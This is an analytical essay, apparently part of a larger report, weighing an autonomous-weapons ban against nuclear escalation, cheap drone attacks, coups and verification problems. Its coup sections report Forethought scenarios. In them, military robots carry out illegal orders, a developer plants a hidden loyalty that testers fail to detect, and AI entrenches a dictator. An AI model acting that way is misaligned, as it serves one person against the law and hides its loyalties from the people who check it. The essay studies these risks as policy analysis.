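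### Software in nuclear warning and command

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported with its highest level of confidence that the United States had launched five missiles. A siren sounded and the word "launch" flashed on a red screen. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the odds that the attack was real were about even, but he correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green suggest that the warning would have been easier to doubt if the system had displayed the flash that the satellites measured instead of the conclusion that missiles had been launched.

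The Soviet system did not use machine learning, which would bring problems of its own. Engineers have no data from real nuclear attacks, so they would have to train warning software on simulations. Such software can also strengthen the fears of the people who use it. In the early 1980s the KGB ran a program called VRYAN, which compared Soviet and American strength so that Soviet leaders would know when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to feed it information that matched their leaders' belief that the United States wanted the ability to win a nuclear war, and the program's results then made the leaders more afraid.

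Better software might also have helped Petrov. Faster detection would leave more time to think before a missile landed, and more data could expose a false alarm. In 2019 Horowitz and his co-authors left open whether automation would make nuclear war more or less likely overall. In 2026 Horowitz still saw too little evidence to support even a weak empirical claim.

He predicts that the more a government trusts its second-strike force, the less likely it is to risk dangerous automation, because it has less to gain. A government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders or destroy its missiles has more reason to hand decisions to machines, and he names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as candidates. If he is right, the hunt for submarines also affects nuclear command, because a state whose submarines seemed exposed would be more tempted to automate its response.

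The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it fully entered service. Officers would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it could not reach the military leadership, it would give officers in a bunker the authority to launch. Former Soviet officers said its purpose was to calm their own leaders. A leader who knew retaliation was certain could wait out an ambiguous warning instead of firing at once. Automation can therefore reduce the pressure to strike first, though it also removes some of the people who might catch a mistake.

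Uncrewed aircraft and submarines that carry nuclear weapons involve a similar trade-off. They could stay on patrol longer than any crew, which might reassure a government that fears a surprise attack. But nobody aboard could deal with a malfunction, and countries sometimes lose control of uncrewed vehicles, as the United States did when one of its stealth drones came down in Iran in 2011. Russia's Poseidon is the closest known example, and the 2019 paper found no evidence that it can choose its own target. Its slowness may be the greater problem, since at its reported top speed of 70 knots it would take about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait to New York. If Russia could not recall it, it might still be on its way while the two governments were negotiating an end to the war.

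A ban on autonomous weapons would hardly affect any of this. Warning software does not attack anything. A system that automatically launched missiles at targets officers had chosen years earlier might meet a very broad definition of an autonomous weapon, but the CCW covers conventional weapons. A ban could help indirectly if it kept armed drones away from missile submarines, because the countries that operate those submarines would then be less inclined to automate.

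### An experiment on automated nuclear threats

A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten a rival. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel should win, because the other driver knows that only one of them can still swerve. Similarly, a threat to start a nuclear war may be easier to believe if a computer will carry it out regardless of the consequences.

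Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea in Britain. Participants read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. After answering questions about this vague warning, they read a version in which Putin explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In some versions Putin would decide whether to launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically.

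The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public. On average, they put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. About 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% when Putin kept the decision. In the second study, with about 1,060 people, the researchers removed a sentence stressing that a computer rather than Putin would have the final say. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on whether people wanted to defy it.

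The 117 members of the British parliament in the third study reacted differently. They thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out the threat whether it was automated (39.1%) or not (38.5%), but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

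The scenario also gave automation its best chance of working, because participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, a government would struggle to prove what its software would do. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* compares this to a driver who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window, and so loses control of the car without the other driver knowing. The experiments therefore show a possible temptation to automate nuclear threats, but a weak one among the people who would make the decisions.

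### Promises of human control

Governments have mostly discussed the control of nuclear weapons separately from autonomous weapons. After Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, the American and Chinese governments each published a summary of the talks affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in a joint paper in 2022. In a May 2026 report, Russia wrote that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

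A later understanding between the United States and China is broader but less well documented. After President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. In its own account, China called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

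None of these promises is a treaty, and they vary in scope. The 2024 summaries concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a 2026 report, the United States also promised to keep a person in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decision, which would include the warning the president relies on. A president who ordered a launch because of a mistaken AI assessment that nobody had checked would still have kept the human control described in the 2024 summaries.

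Kimball therefore considers keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. He also wants nuclear powers to keep AI warning software physically disconnected from launch systems and to avoid using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons. Horowitz also supports an agreement on human control of launch decisions, but he thinks the states least confident in their second-strike forces are the most likely to automate and the least willing to join.

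### Maven and the pace of conventional war

Decision-support systems could raise the risk of nuclear war even if they are not connected to nuclear weapons. An army that finds and attacks targets much faster than a nuclear-armed enemy might win so quickly that the enemy felt it had to threaten nuclear use early. Horowitz thinks people can exaggerate this danger, because nuclear powers already plan for defeat in a conventional war. He is more concerned about countries whose conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, since an attack meant to weaken the conventional forces could also put the nuclear forces at risk. According to Kimball, the Pentagon plans to integrate the two.

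The United States used a system of this kind against Iran in 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets during the American and Israeli air strikes of February to April. The system is the successor to Project Maven, which began as an effort to process drone video automatically. Klare lists Maven among "automatic targeting systems", but he describes it as helping to find targets, not attacking them, which makes it a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon.

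How much control people kept in practice is harder to judge. It depends on how long officers spent checking each target and how often they rejected one, and Klare gives no figures for either. The time available can shrink a great deal even if a person still reviews every target. Ten officers who each work 12 hours a day can spend 24 minutes on each target if software proposes 300 a day, but only 2.4 minutes if it proposes 3,000.

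Like other decision-support systems, Maven falls outside the main proposals for a ban. UN members held separate talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026 and considered ideas ranging from a binding prohibition on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend.

The Iran campaign is also limited evidence about nuclear risk, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. A nuclear power attacked at the same pace might behave very differently. On the other hand, *A Stable Nuclear Future?* points out that software that can interpret large amounts of surveillance data could reassure leaders that no surprise attack was coming.

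### Nuclear dangers that a ban could reduce

The sceptics are largely right about strategic stability. Sensors, warning software, remotely operated drones and decision-support systems could all weaken nuclear deterrence, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover them. But some nuclear dangers do come from autonomous weapons, including armed drones that hunt submarines. An autonomous weapon in a conventional war might also mistakenly destroy a command post that serves nuclear forces as well as conventional ones. Clashes at machine speed could draw two nuclear powers into a war that then escalates.

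Swarms might also make one side so strong in conventional war that its rival would rely more on nuclear weapons. Russian strategists have written that robotic systems could one day achieve battlefield results comparable to those of nuclear weapons. Horowitz and his co-authors note that the effect could also be the opposite, because robots are cheap enough to help weaker countries catch up. A country that could defend itself with drones would have less need to threaten nuclear war.

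A total ban would deal with most of these dangers if states obeyed it. The two-tier approach would at best limit them, and a ban on slaughterbots alone would hardly affect them. The case that any of these treaties would help prevent nuclear war therefore rests on a modest reduction in risk.

### Soldiers' lives against the risk of nuclear war

Even a modest reduction could be worth a great deal, because a nuclear war would kill so many people. Let *N* be the number of lives that autonomous weapons save in ordinary wars, *M* the number of people a nuclear war would kill, and *d* the amount by which the weapons raise its probability. The weapons cost more lives than they save, on average, if *dM* is greater than *N*, or in other words if

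*d* > *N*/*M*.

Aguirre assumed that a large nuclear war would kill between 1 billion and 7 billion people in its first year, and cited estimates of its probability over the next few decades that ranged from about 0.5% to 20%. He then supposed that autonomous weapons raised that probability by a tenth of its value. At the bottom of both ranges, the probability rises by 0.05 percentage points and expected deaths rise by 500,000. At the top, the probability rises by 2 points and expected deaths rise by 140 million. Aguirre thought it very unlikely that replacing soldiers could ever save enough lives to offset these expected deaths.

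Bogosian replied that combining two extreme assumptions gives an implausible result at either end of the range. With the middle values he preferred, 4 billion deaths and a 10% probability, the extra toll is 40 million, about sixty times the 650,000 lives he thought automation might save. But 650,000 is still more than Aguirre's lowest figure, so Aguirre's claim does not hold across his whole range.

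Wars have since become deadlier. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, recorded about 129,000 battle-related deaths in conflicts involving states in 2024, compared with the 87,000 a year that Bogosian used. His 25% cut for 30 years would now save about 970,000 lives, and the break-even rise in the probability of nuclear war goes from 0.016 to 0.024 percentage points. Even four times as many deaths a year would raise it only to about 0.1 points.

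The next table uses the newer figure and again assumes that a nuclear war would kill 4 billion people. It also assumes that a ban would give up all 970,000 lives.

| Effect of a ban on the probability of nuclear war | Expected nuclear deaths prevented | Net lives saved by the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 percentage point | 40 million | 39 million |
| Falls by 0.1 points | 4 million | 3 million |
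| Falls by 0.024 points | 970,000 | About zero |
| Falls by 0.01 points | 400,000 | −570,000 |
| No change | 0 | −970,000 |
| Rises by 0.1 points | −4 million | −5 million |

The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If remotely operated weapons could save three-quarters of the same soldiers, a ban would lead to only about 240,000 additional deaths and would need to lower the probability of nuclear war by just 0.006 percentage points. Counting the harm to later generations would lower the break-even point further. But Bogosian pointed out that a nuclear war might not include major attacks on cities. If it killed 100 million people rather than 4 billion, a ban would have to lower the probability by almost a full percentage point.

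The calculation also shows a gap in the sceptical argument, because autonomous weapons could be a minor source of nuclear risk and still be worth banning. Suppose all military uses of AI together raised the probability of nuclear war by 1 percentage point, and the weapons that a ban removed accounted for only a twentieth of that increase. The ban would still prevent 2 million expected deaths, about twice the number of lives it gave up.

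This does not show that a ban would lower the risk at all. Autonomous defences can protect nuclear forces and warning radars from attack, and a ban that removed them might make a first strike more tempting. Neither Aguirre nor Bogosian measured the effect. The estimates of the probability of nuclear war that Aguirre cites differ by a factor of 40, so nobody could detect a change of 0.024 points.

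People can judge whether a particular ban would raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. Rules that kept armed drones away from missile submarines and nuclear command posts, or that stopped rival navies from returning fire automatically, would probably lower it. A ban on slaughterbots alone would have little effect either way, so its supporters need a different argument.

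## Mass attacks by small groups and armies that cannot refuse orders

The main argument for banning slaughterbots is that they would let a few people commit violence that used to need many willing participants. A terrorist leader has to recruit killers, and a dictator needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd. A remotely operated weapon still needs an operator, who can refuse, so the difference between autonomy and remote control matters more to this argument than it does to protecting soldiers' lives or calming a crisis.

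### Four hundred dollars a death

Aguirre classes some anti-personnel autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction. He defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person directly kill many people with very little support, and in particular without commanding an army. Guns, tanks and aircraft do not qualify, because the deaths they cause are roughly proportional to the number of people using them. He rejects definitions that require physical destruction or indiscriminate killing, because chemical weapons count even though they leave buildings standing, and a biological weapon that killed only certain people would surely count too.

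He estimated that mass production could cut the price of a slaughterbot to $100. If half of them killed someone, each death would cost $200, and he doubled this to $400 to allow for delivery. At that price, 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. For comparison, he cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear explosion over San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. An $80 million warhead would also cost $400 per death, but only a country that had already spent billions on development could build one.

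Unlike a nuclear weapon, the drones could choose their victims and leave a city intact. Aguirre accepts that a responsible army could use this ability to spare children and the wounded. But he thinks it also makes the weapons more likely to be used, because killers could single out an ethnic group they hated, and an invader could seize undamaged territory. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone-swarm consultant, agrees that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction. But he expects them to be a poor strategic deterrent, so a government might have less reason to hold them in reserve than it has with nuclear weapons.

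Cost per death is a poor measure of the danger. When a reader of his 2017 post raised the threat of cheap drones, Bogosian replied that a bullet can already kill someone for 25 cents. Another comment pointed out that the main cost of a shooting is labour, which autonomy reduces. This argument is stronger and fits Aguirre's definition, which depends on how many people one person can kill rather than what each death costs.

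### Costs on the Ukrainian front

Aguirre's price now looks plausible. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says killing a Russian soldier cost about $918 on average over the past year, which is 2.3 times Aguirre's figure. Reuters reported his number in *Exclusive-Ukraine's drone commander wants to cut Crimea off from Russia* (2026) but could not verify it. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* makes the same comparison and concludes that Ukraine's drones have almost reached Aguirre's price.

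Focus' *Менее 1000 долларов* explains that Brovdi's earlier figure of $882 covered only the drones used up for each confirmed kill. The drones cost $300 to $500 each, which implies two or three per kill, close to the two that Aguirre assumed.

The true cost per death is probably higher than $918, because Brovdi's totals may include the wounded. Reuters gives his total for the first five months of 2026 as more than 50,900 Russians killed, or about 10,200 a month. Focus reports a similar number for April, 10,581, but describes these soldiers as killed or hit.

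The $882 also leaves out labour. "For one pilot to make a kill, a whole machine must work behind him," Brovdi said in Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them*. His units make up 2.5% of Ukraine's armed forces, which President Zelensky put at 880,000 people in early 2025. That would mean the drone units have about 22,000 members and inflicted between two and three casualties per member in five months. By Aguirre's definition, their drones are conventional weapons, because killing more people takes more staff.

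Most of these drones also have pilots. Founders Pledge calls slaughterbots a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields and mentions early reports of a drone that locks onto soldiers' faces before firing. That is a stronger claim than campaigners made in November 2026, when they said armies had used independent drones only in select instances. The war has confirmed that the hardware is cheap, but not that one person can direct thousands of drones.

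### Range, warning and shelter

In comments on Aguirre's essay, Bogosian argued that a mass attack on a city would be much harder than the price of the drones suggests. The cheapest drones fly only about 100 metres, and consumer models that fly several kilometres cost several hundred dollars or more. Drones released from one place would therefore threaten a limited area. At 20 kilometres an hour, they would take half an hour to travel 10 kilometres, by which time people would have heard them or been warned by phone. Most people are in a building or vehicle at any given moment and would only have to stay there until the drones' batteries ran out. Killing 100,000 people at Aguirre's success rate would take 200,000 drones, which Bogosian thought far beyond the means of any terrorist group.

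Aguirre replied that this was speculation about how attack and defence would develop, and that it assumed attackers would improve little and governments would protect every crowded place. Even if the defences worked, people would have to pay for them and live with the fear. He agreed that terrorists were unlikely to build such an arsenal, but was more worried about smaller states, which could make the weapons or buy them from exporters such as China and Turkey. He added that once a state has weapons, others can acquire them, as Hezbollah did from Syria.

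The war in Ukraine has weakened the objection about range, since drones that cost $300 to $500 now fly much further than 100 metres. It has also shown that a state can reach the necessary scale. If each casualty took two or three drones, Brovdi's units used roughly 90,000 to 150,000 drones against soldiers in five months. But a wartime industry supplied those units, and they did not have to hide. Bogosian's objections are still convincing reasons to doubt that terrorists could kill 100,000 people in an attack, but much weaker reasons to doubt that they could kill a few hundred.

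Forecasters think a smaller attack is likely. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have estimated the chance that slaughterbots will kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035. Their estimate was 68% on a copy of the question page, *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict* by Wombat, that appears to date from late 2024, and 80% on a copy from October 2025. Founders Pledge reported 75% in 2026. Only about 50 to 60 people contributed to the first two estimates. Fifty deaths is also a low threshold for mass destruction, since one man with a lorry killed 86 people in Nice in 2016.

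Aguirre also fears assassinations, because an autonomous weapon spares the killer physical risk, some of the danger of being caught, and the experience of killing someone. Bogosian answered in 2019 that a murderer with one victim in mind would do better to pilot a drone remotely. Autonomy would help mainly where the target could jam the radio link. Mexican drug cartels have since killed people with remotely operated drones, which supports his point. A ban on autonomy would therefore do little to prevent the murder of individuals.

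### How numbers change attack and defence

Bogosian told Aguirre that anyone who imagines better drones for attack should also imagine better drones for defense. Which side gains more may depend on how many drones there are. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that when attacker and defender expand their forces in step, the growth often helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

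Their model of a ground invasion shows why. The defender spreads troops evenly along a border, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. Suppose there are ten crossings, each with room for ten soldiers from each side, and each defender stops one attacker. If both sides have 10 soldiers, the attacker sends all of them to one crossing, where there is one defender, and nine get through. If both have 50, the attacker sends ten soldiers to each of five crossings, against five defenders at each, and 25 get through. If both have 100, ten attackers face ten defenders at every crossing, and none get through.

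Missile defence works differently. Suppose an attacker fires *A* missiles at a ship, the ship fires *D* interceptors and shares them equally among the missiles, each interceptor succeeds with probability *P*, and a missile that gets past them hits with probability *Q*. The expected number of hits is

*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

Doubling both *A* and *D* doubles the number of hits. The table assumes one interceptor per missile, an 80% chance of interception, and a certain hit for any missile that gets past.

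| Units on each side | Soldiers who cross the border | Missiles that hit the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 50 | 25 | 10 |
| 90 | 9 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

The ship cannot fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might come closer, since they can hover, coordinate and fight several attackers in turn. They call it plausible but far from certain that very large numbers would eventually favour the defender.

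A city at peace is a long way from that point. It would need drones over every street at all times, whereas an attacker needs them in one place for a few minutes. The examples with equal forces leave out that a government can spend far more than a terrorist group, but the government has to spread that spending over every possible target. Growth in the number of drones is therefore more likely to protect an aircraft carrier than a city's residents.

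Predictions of this kind have a poor record. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), a shorter article by Garfinkel and Dafoe, notes that most analysts before the First World War failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defender. *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, a study that draws on radar engineering and air-defence operations, challenges the common view that drones favour the attacker. However, it examines modern air-defence systems, which few public squares have, so its findings may not apply to attacks there.

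### Groups that adapt civilian drones

A treaty among states would not bind terrorists. Bogosian argued in 2019 that terrorists were unlikely to steal military targeting software, which usually depends on military hardware, but could adapt civilian technology. Universities, farm-equipment makers and delivery companies develop software that steers drones around obstacles. No government is likely to ban that work, and its many peaceful uses would make inspection harder. A ban on military weapons would therefore do little to stop a small attack with converted drones.

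Aguirre accepts that a treaty could not keep determined people from getting such weapons forever. But he sees a large difference between what amateurs can build and what major powers would produce in an open arms race. A group that converts drones itself has to find the parts, make the software reliable and avoid the police, and it could avoid most of these difficulties by buying finished weapons from a dealer. A treaty that stopped manufacturers from producing and exporting anti-personnel autonomous weapons could therefore prevent some larger attacks, if the main drone exporters joined. It could also require each member to outlaw private manufacture, as the Biological Weapons Convention does for germ weapons.

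A treaty limiting these weapons might also lead people to spend less on defences against them. A reader of Aguirre's essay suggested this, and Aguirre thought it was probably true. A city could then be less prepared for the attacks that the treaty failed to stop. Governments could avoid this by continuing to pay for defences after they signed, as Aguirre recommends.

### Soldiers who change sides

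Terrorists would use autonomous weapons because they have few followers, whereas a dictator may have a large army but be unsure that it will obey. In April 2018, uniformed soldiers joined protesters in the Armenian capital, and the prime minister resigned the same day. In Sudan, protests began in December 2018, and in April 2019 some soldiers protected demonstrators from the security services before the army removed President Omar al-Bashir. In his 2019 review, Bogosian cited both revolutions as evidence that soldiers who break with a government can help bring it down. He also cited Bolivia, whose president stepped down in 2019 under pressure from the police and the army.

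Stephan and Chenoweth found that 53% of major nonviolent resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, against 26% of violent ones. Chenoweth writes in *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017), on Dawson College's website, that defections by security forces greatly increased the chances of success.

This does not prove that defections cause governments to fall, because soldiers may change sides when they see that the government is already losing. They may also act for their own reasons. Chenoweth's article questions whether crowds forced part of the Egyptian regime to turn against the rest. According to *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025), the evidence that nonviolent campaigns lead to more defections is limited and mixed. Still, a ruler whose troops might refuse an order, for whatever reason, has to consider that before giving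 it.

Rulers can reduce this risk without machines by dividing their forces into separate services. According to Peace Science Digest, the likelihood of defection in an average country is 76% when its security forces are minimally divided and 14% when they are moderately divided. In Sudan, for example, a separate paramilitary force attacked the protesters' camp in June 2019, after the army had removed Bashir, and killed more than 100 people. Machines would therefore add most to the power of rulers who still depend on a single army, because rulers with divided forces already face less risk of defection.

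### Obedience by design

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes how machines could remove the need for willing soldiers. Even dictators now rely on other people to fight, govern and work for them, which spreads power through society. Robots that could do everything a soldier does might obey one person.

In one of the report's scenarios, a government buys such robots in a hurry because it fears a rival power. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Forethought adds that a plotter might need only a fraction of the armed forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out. A developer could also build in a hidden loyalty that testers fail to find.

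All this would require machines that can patrol a street, search a house and guard a palace, which no army yet has. An armed drone can kill people but can't do these jobs. That may be enough for a government that mainly wants to frighten people off the streets.

A reader of Bogosian's 2017 post suggested that a president who lost an election but still controlled the robots might use them to remove the human guards who would otherwise escort the president out of the White House. Bogosian replied that machines able to organise and lead large formations would probably need general intelligence, so people could demand that they have a decent moral compass. Another reader objected that many machines with narrow skills might do the job together without any of them understanding all of it. Bogosian answered that narrow machines might be easier to give ethical rules, but that would help only if the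 person in charge wanted the rules to work.

Aguirre points out that an owner may lose control of a weapon that can refuse orders, but if the weapon cannot refuse, a commander who orders a massacre no longer has to worry that the troops will object. Designers could try to build a weapon that refuses only illegal orders to kill and always accepts an order to stop. The weapon would still have to recognise an illegal order, and someone would have to decide who could change its rules.

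### Why Bogosian ranked this above accidents

In 2019 Bogosian concluded that the debate should shift from accidents and moral dilemmas to who would control autonomous weapons in a domestic struggle for power, a question he thought was more important and more neglected. Armies have their own reasons to avoid accidents, but a ruler who wants to crush a protest sees total obedience as an advantage.

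He was not sure that machines would make rulers stronger. Rebels could acquire AI too, and they usually succeed by political means or by avoiding open battle. He cited a finding by Lyall and Wilson (2009) that mechanised armies do worse against insurgents, and expected robots to provoke a similar backlash. Automation could also leave a government with fewer soldiers. An automatic air-defence gun could not replace the crew that a government would otherwise send to guard the palace from a crowd.

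He also suggested that machines might push opponents towards peaceful protest, which succeeds more often, though he called this debatable. This is the weakest of his doubts, since if peaceful protest works partly because soldiers defect, it should work less well against machines, which cannot change sides. The backlash against mechanised armies is a better reason for doubt, but it protects people less if a ruler no longer needs the public's cooperation.

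Even if machines did make governments more stable, Bogosian did not assume this would be bad, because many rebellions make life worse and weak states can collapse into civil war. But a commenter persuaded him that liberal states are less likely to use the weapons for policing, so the extra stability would go disproportionately to bad regimes.

He expected governments with autonomous weapons to commit slightly fewer mass killings. He argued that the killers in history's worst cases seldom objected to their orders, so replacing them with machines would remove little restraint, and that machines would not rape or take revenge. This may be right about killings by committed followers. The argument is weaker for governments that held back because they doubted their troops would obey, since the historical record doesn't include massacres that rulers never dared to order.

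### A rule against targeting a state's own people

As a safeguard, Bogosian proposed that, for the time being, autonomous weapons should refuse to target their own country's people under any circumstances. He thought this was feasible in the United States, where even police use of facial recognition was controversial.

The rule would be hard to build into a machine. Citizenship cannot be determined from a camera image, and a government could call protesters foreign agents. A simpler version would stop the weapons from attacking anyone inside the country's borders, but then they could not attack invading troops there. Either version would also need protection from the ruler it was meant to restrain, who might order engineers to remove it. Democracies could put the software under the control of courts or the legislature, but the rulers most likely to abuse the weapons would not give up that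 control.

Forethought's proposals rely less on what a machine can recognise. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Independent teams would also check the systems for hidden loyalties. A plotter would then have to win over several people, much as one does now. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could dismantle many of these safeguards, so they work best if a country adopts them before anyone can seize power.

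### The risk of lasting dictatorship

A dictatorship whose soldiers could not turn against it might last much longer than earlier ones. A reader of Aguirre's essay suggested that permanent worldwide totalitarianism might be about as likely as some catastrophes that could end humanity. The reader wrote that if autonomous weapons meant autocrats no longer needed popular support, that could be one of the weapons' most troubling effects. On this view, political stability is not always good, although much of the case against autonomous weapons depends on preserving it.

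The reader knew of only one set of numerical estimates, by the economist Bryan Caplan. His estimate, based on judgement rather than data, was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

Loyal machines would remove only some of the ways dictatorships end. Rulers also die, quarrel with their heirs, run out of money and lose wars. Forethought argues that advanced AI could deal with several of these problems by replacing a ruler's closest allies and continuing to pursue the ruler's goals indefinitely. That would require AI throughout the government and the economy as well as the army. The reader therefore noted that surveillance and other technologies might deserve more attention than autonomous weapons. Weapons that never refuse an order would matter most at the start, when a new dictator still has opponents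 who could fight back.

### Whether a treaty on warfare would protect protesters

The CCW governs armed conflict. Its parties extended it to civil wars in 2001 but excluded riots and isolated acts of violence. A new protocol that only regulated use would therefore restrict a government fighting an organised rebel army, but not one whose drones fired on an unarmed crowd. The two-tier approach has the same gap if it relies on the laws of war to decide which weapons to prohibit. Human rights law does apply to police, and it generally allows them to kill intentionally only when necessary to protect life. But it has often failed to restrain the governments that worry Bogosian.

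A treaty that banned the production and possession of anti-personnel autonomous weapons would close most of this gap, because a government that obeyed it would have none to use at home. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines works this way and applies "under any circumstances". The ICRC's proposed prohibition on weapons that target people could do the same if states wrote it as a ban on possession. A dictator could refuse to sign, but would then have to build the weapons at home or find a supplier willing to break the ban.

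Even that treaty would not cover machines designed to subdue people without killing them, and neither would any other proposal aimed at lethal weapons. Aguirre notes that these machines could make it too easy for authoritarian governments to control their populations. A dictator may prefer them to slaughterbots, because clearing a square without a massacre creates fewer martyrs.

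## Whether a ban could be checked and kept

A treaty banning possession of anti-personnel autonomous weapons would protect protesters only if governments kept it. Bogosian's fourth premise was that they would not, because states honour arms-control agreements only while the weapons are not vital to their security. Governments also need a way to check whether their rivals are complying, which is unusually hard with autonomous weapons.

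### The same drone with different software

A small drone can carry a camera, a radio, a computer and an explosive charge. It looks the same whether its program sends video to a pilot, who picks the target, or picks the target itself.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) also point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that even if inspectors could read a drone's software, its owner could replace that software after they left. An army can update thousands of drones far more quickly than it can build thousands of missiles.

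The 1987 INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles, banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable test exists for AI, because researchers cannot yet examine a neural network and prove, to the satisfaction of all experts, what it will do.

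A weapons inspector might only need to check whether a drone can fire without a signal from an operator, which is simpler than understanding the whole network. But the check covers only the version of the software that the inspector sees.

### What inspections give away

More intrusive inspections would catch more cheating, but they would also reveal more about the weapons. An inspector who studied a drone's software closely enough to confirm that a person controlled it might also learn which radio frequencies it used and the weaknesses of its camera. A rival could use that knowledge to jam or fool the drone.

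In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control in general. An agreement has to reveal enough to assure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that either could exploit what it learns. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides will keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal. They test the theory on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

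Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

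Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies could count the ships and no one needed inspections. Limits on aircraft would have been harder to check because a factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

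During the INF talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The negotiators settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

Armed drones have more in common with interwar aircraft than with battleships. They are small, many factories can make them, and their parts and navigation software have civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to curb costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology.

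Coe and Vaynman's model also shows why the speed of cheating matters. Leaving out their discount for future benefits, a state will comply if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within a given period, *τ* is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, *S* is the benefit of the deal, *G* is the gain from being newly armed, and *k* is the cost of the effort. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1. If the effort has a 20% chance of success, the rival must detect it at least 37.5% of the time. If the chance of success rises to 30%, the necessary detection rate rises to about 71%.

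A software update could succeed almost at once. The model also assumes that a state reveals its new weapons as soon as it has them, so that it can bargain with them. An army saving autonomous software for the first day of a war would keep it secret, so cheating on a ban could be even harder to deter than the formula implies.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could help by reporting only whether a state had complied. But each side would have to trust that the inspector was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated the team, as the CIA did in Iraq. Better sensors could also help states check on each other from a distance, though satellites cannot detect what software a drone has.

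Vaynman argues in a later book that leadership transitions and social unrest can also lead rivals to try arms control, with light monitoring in some cases and intensive inspections in others.

### Records, hardware limits and investigations

Supporters of a ban have proposed ways around the software problem. Altmann and Mark Gubrud, who belong to the same campaigning committee, set out an early plan in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Altmann argues that armed forces could keep secure records to prove that people controlled the attacks made by their uncrewed vehicles.

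Such a system could work as follows:

1. When an operator approves an attack, a sealed recorder on the weapon or at the control station stores the image, the time and the command.
2. The army computes a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data, and deposits it with an international body. The code reveals nothing about the weapon.
3. If another state disputes the attack, the army hands over the record, and the body checks that it matches the fingerprint.

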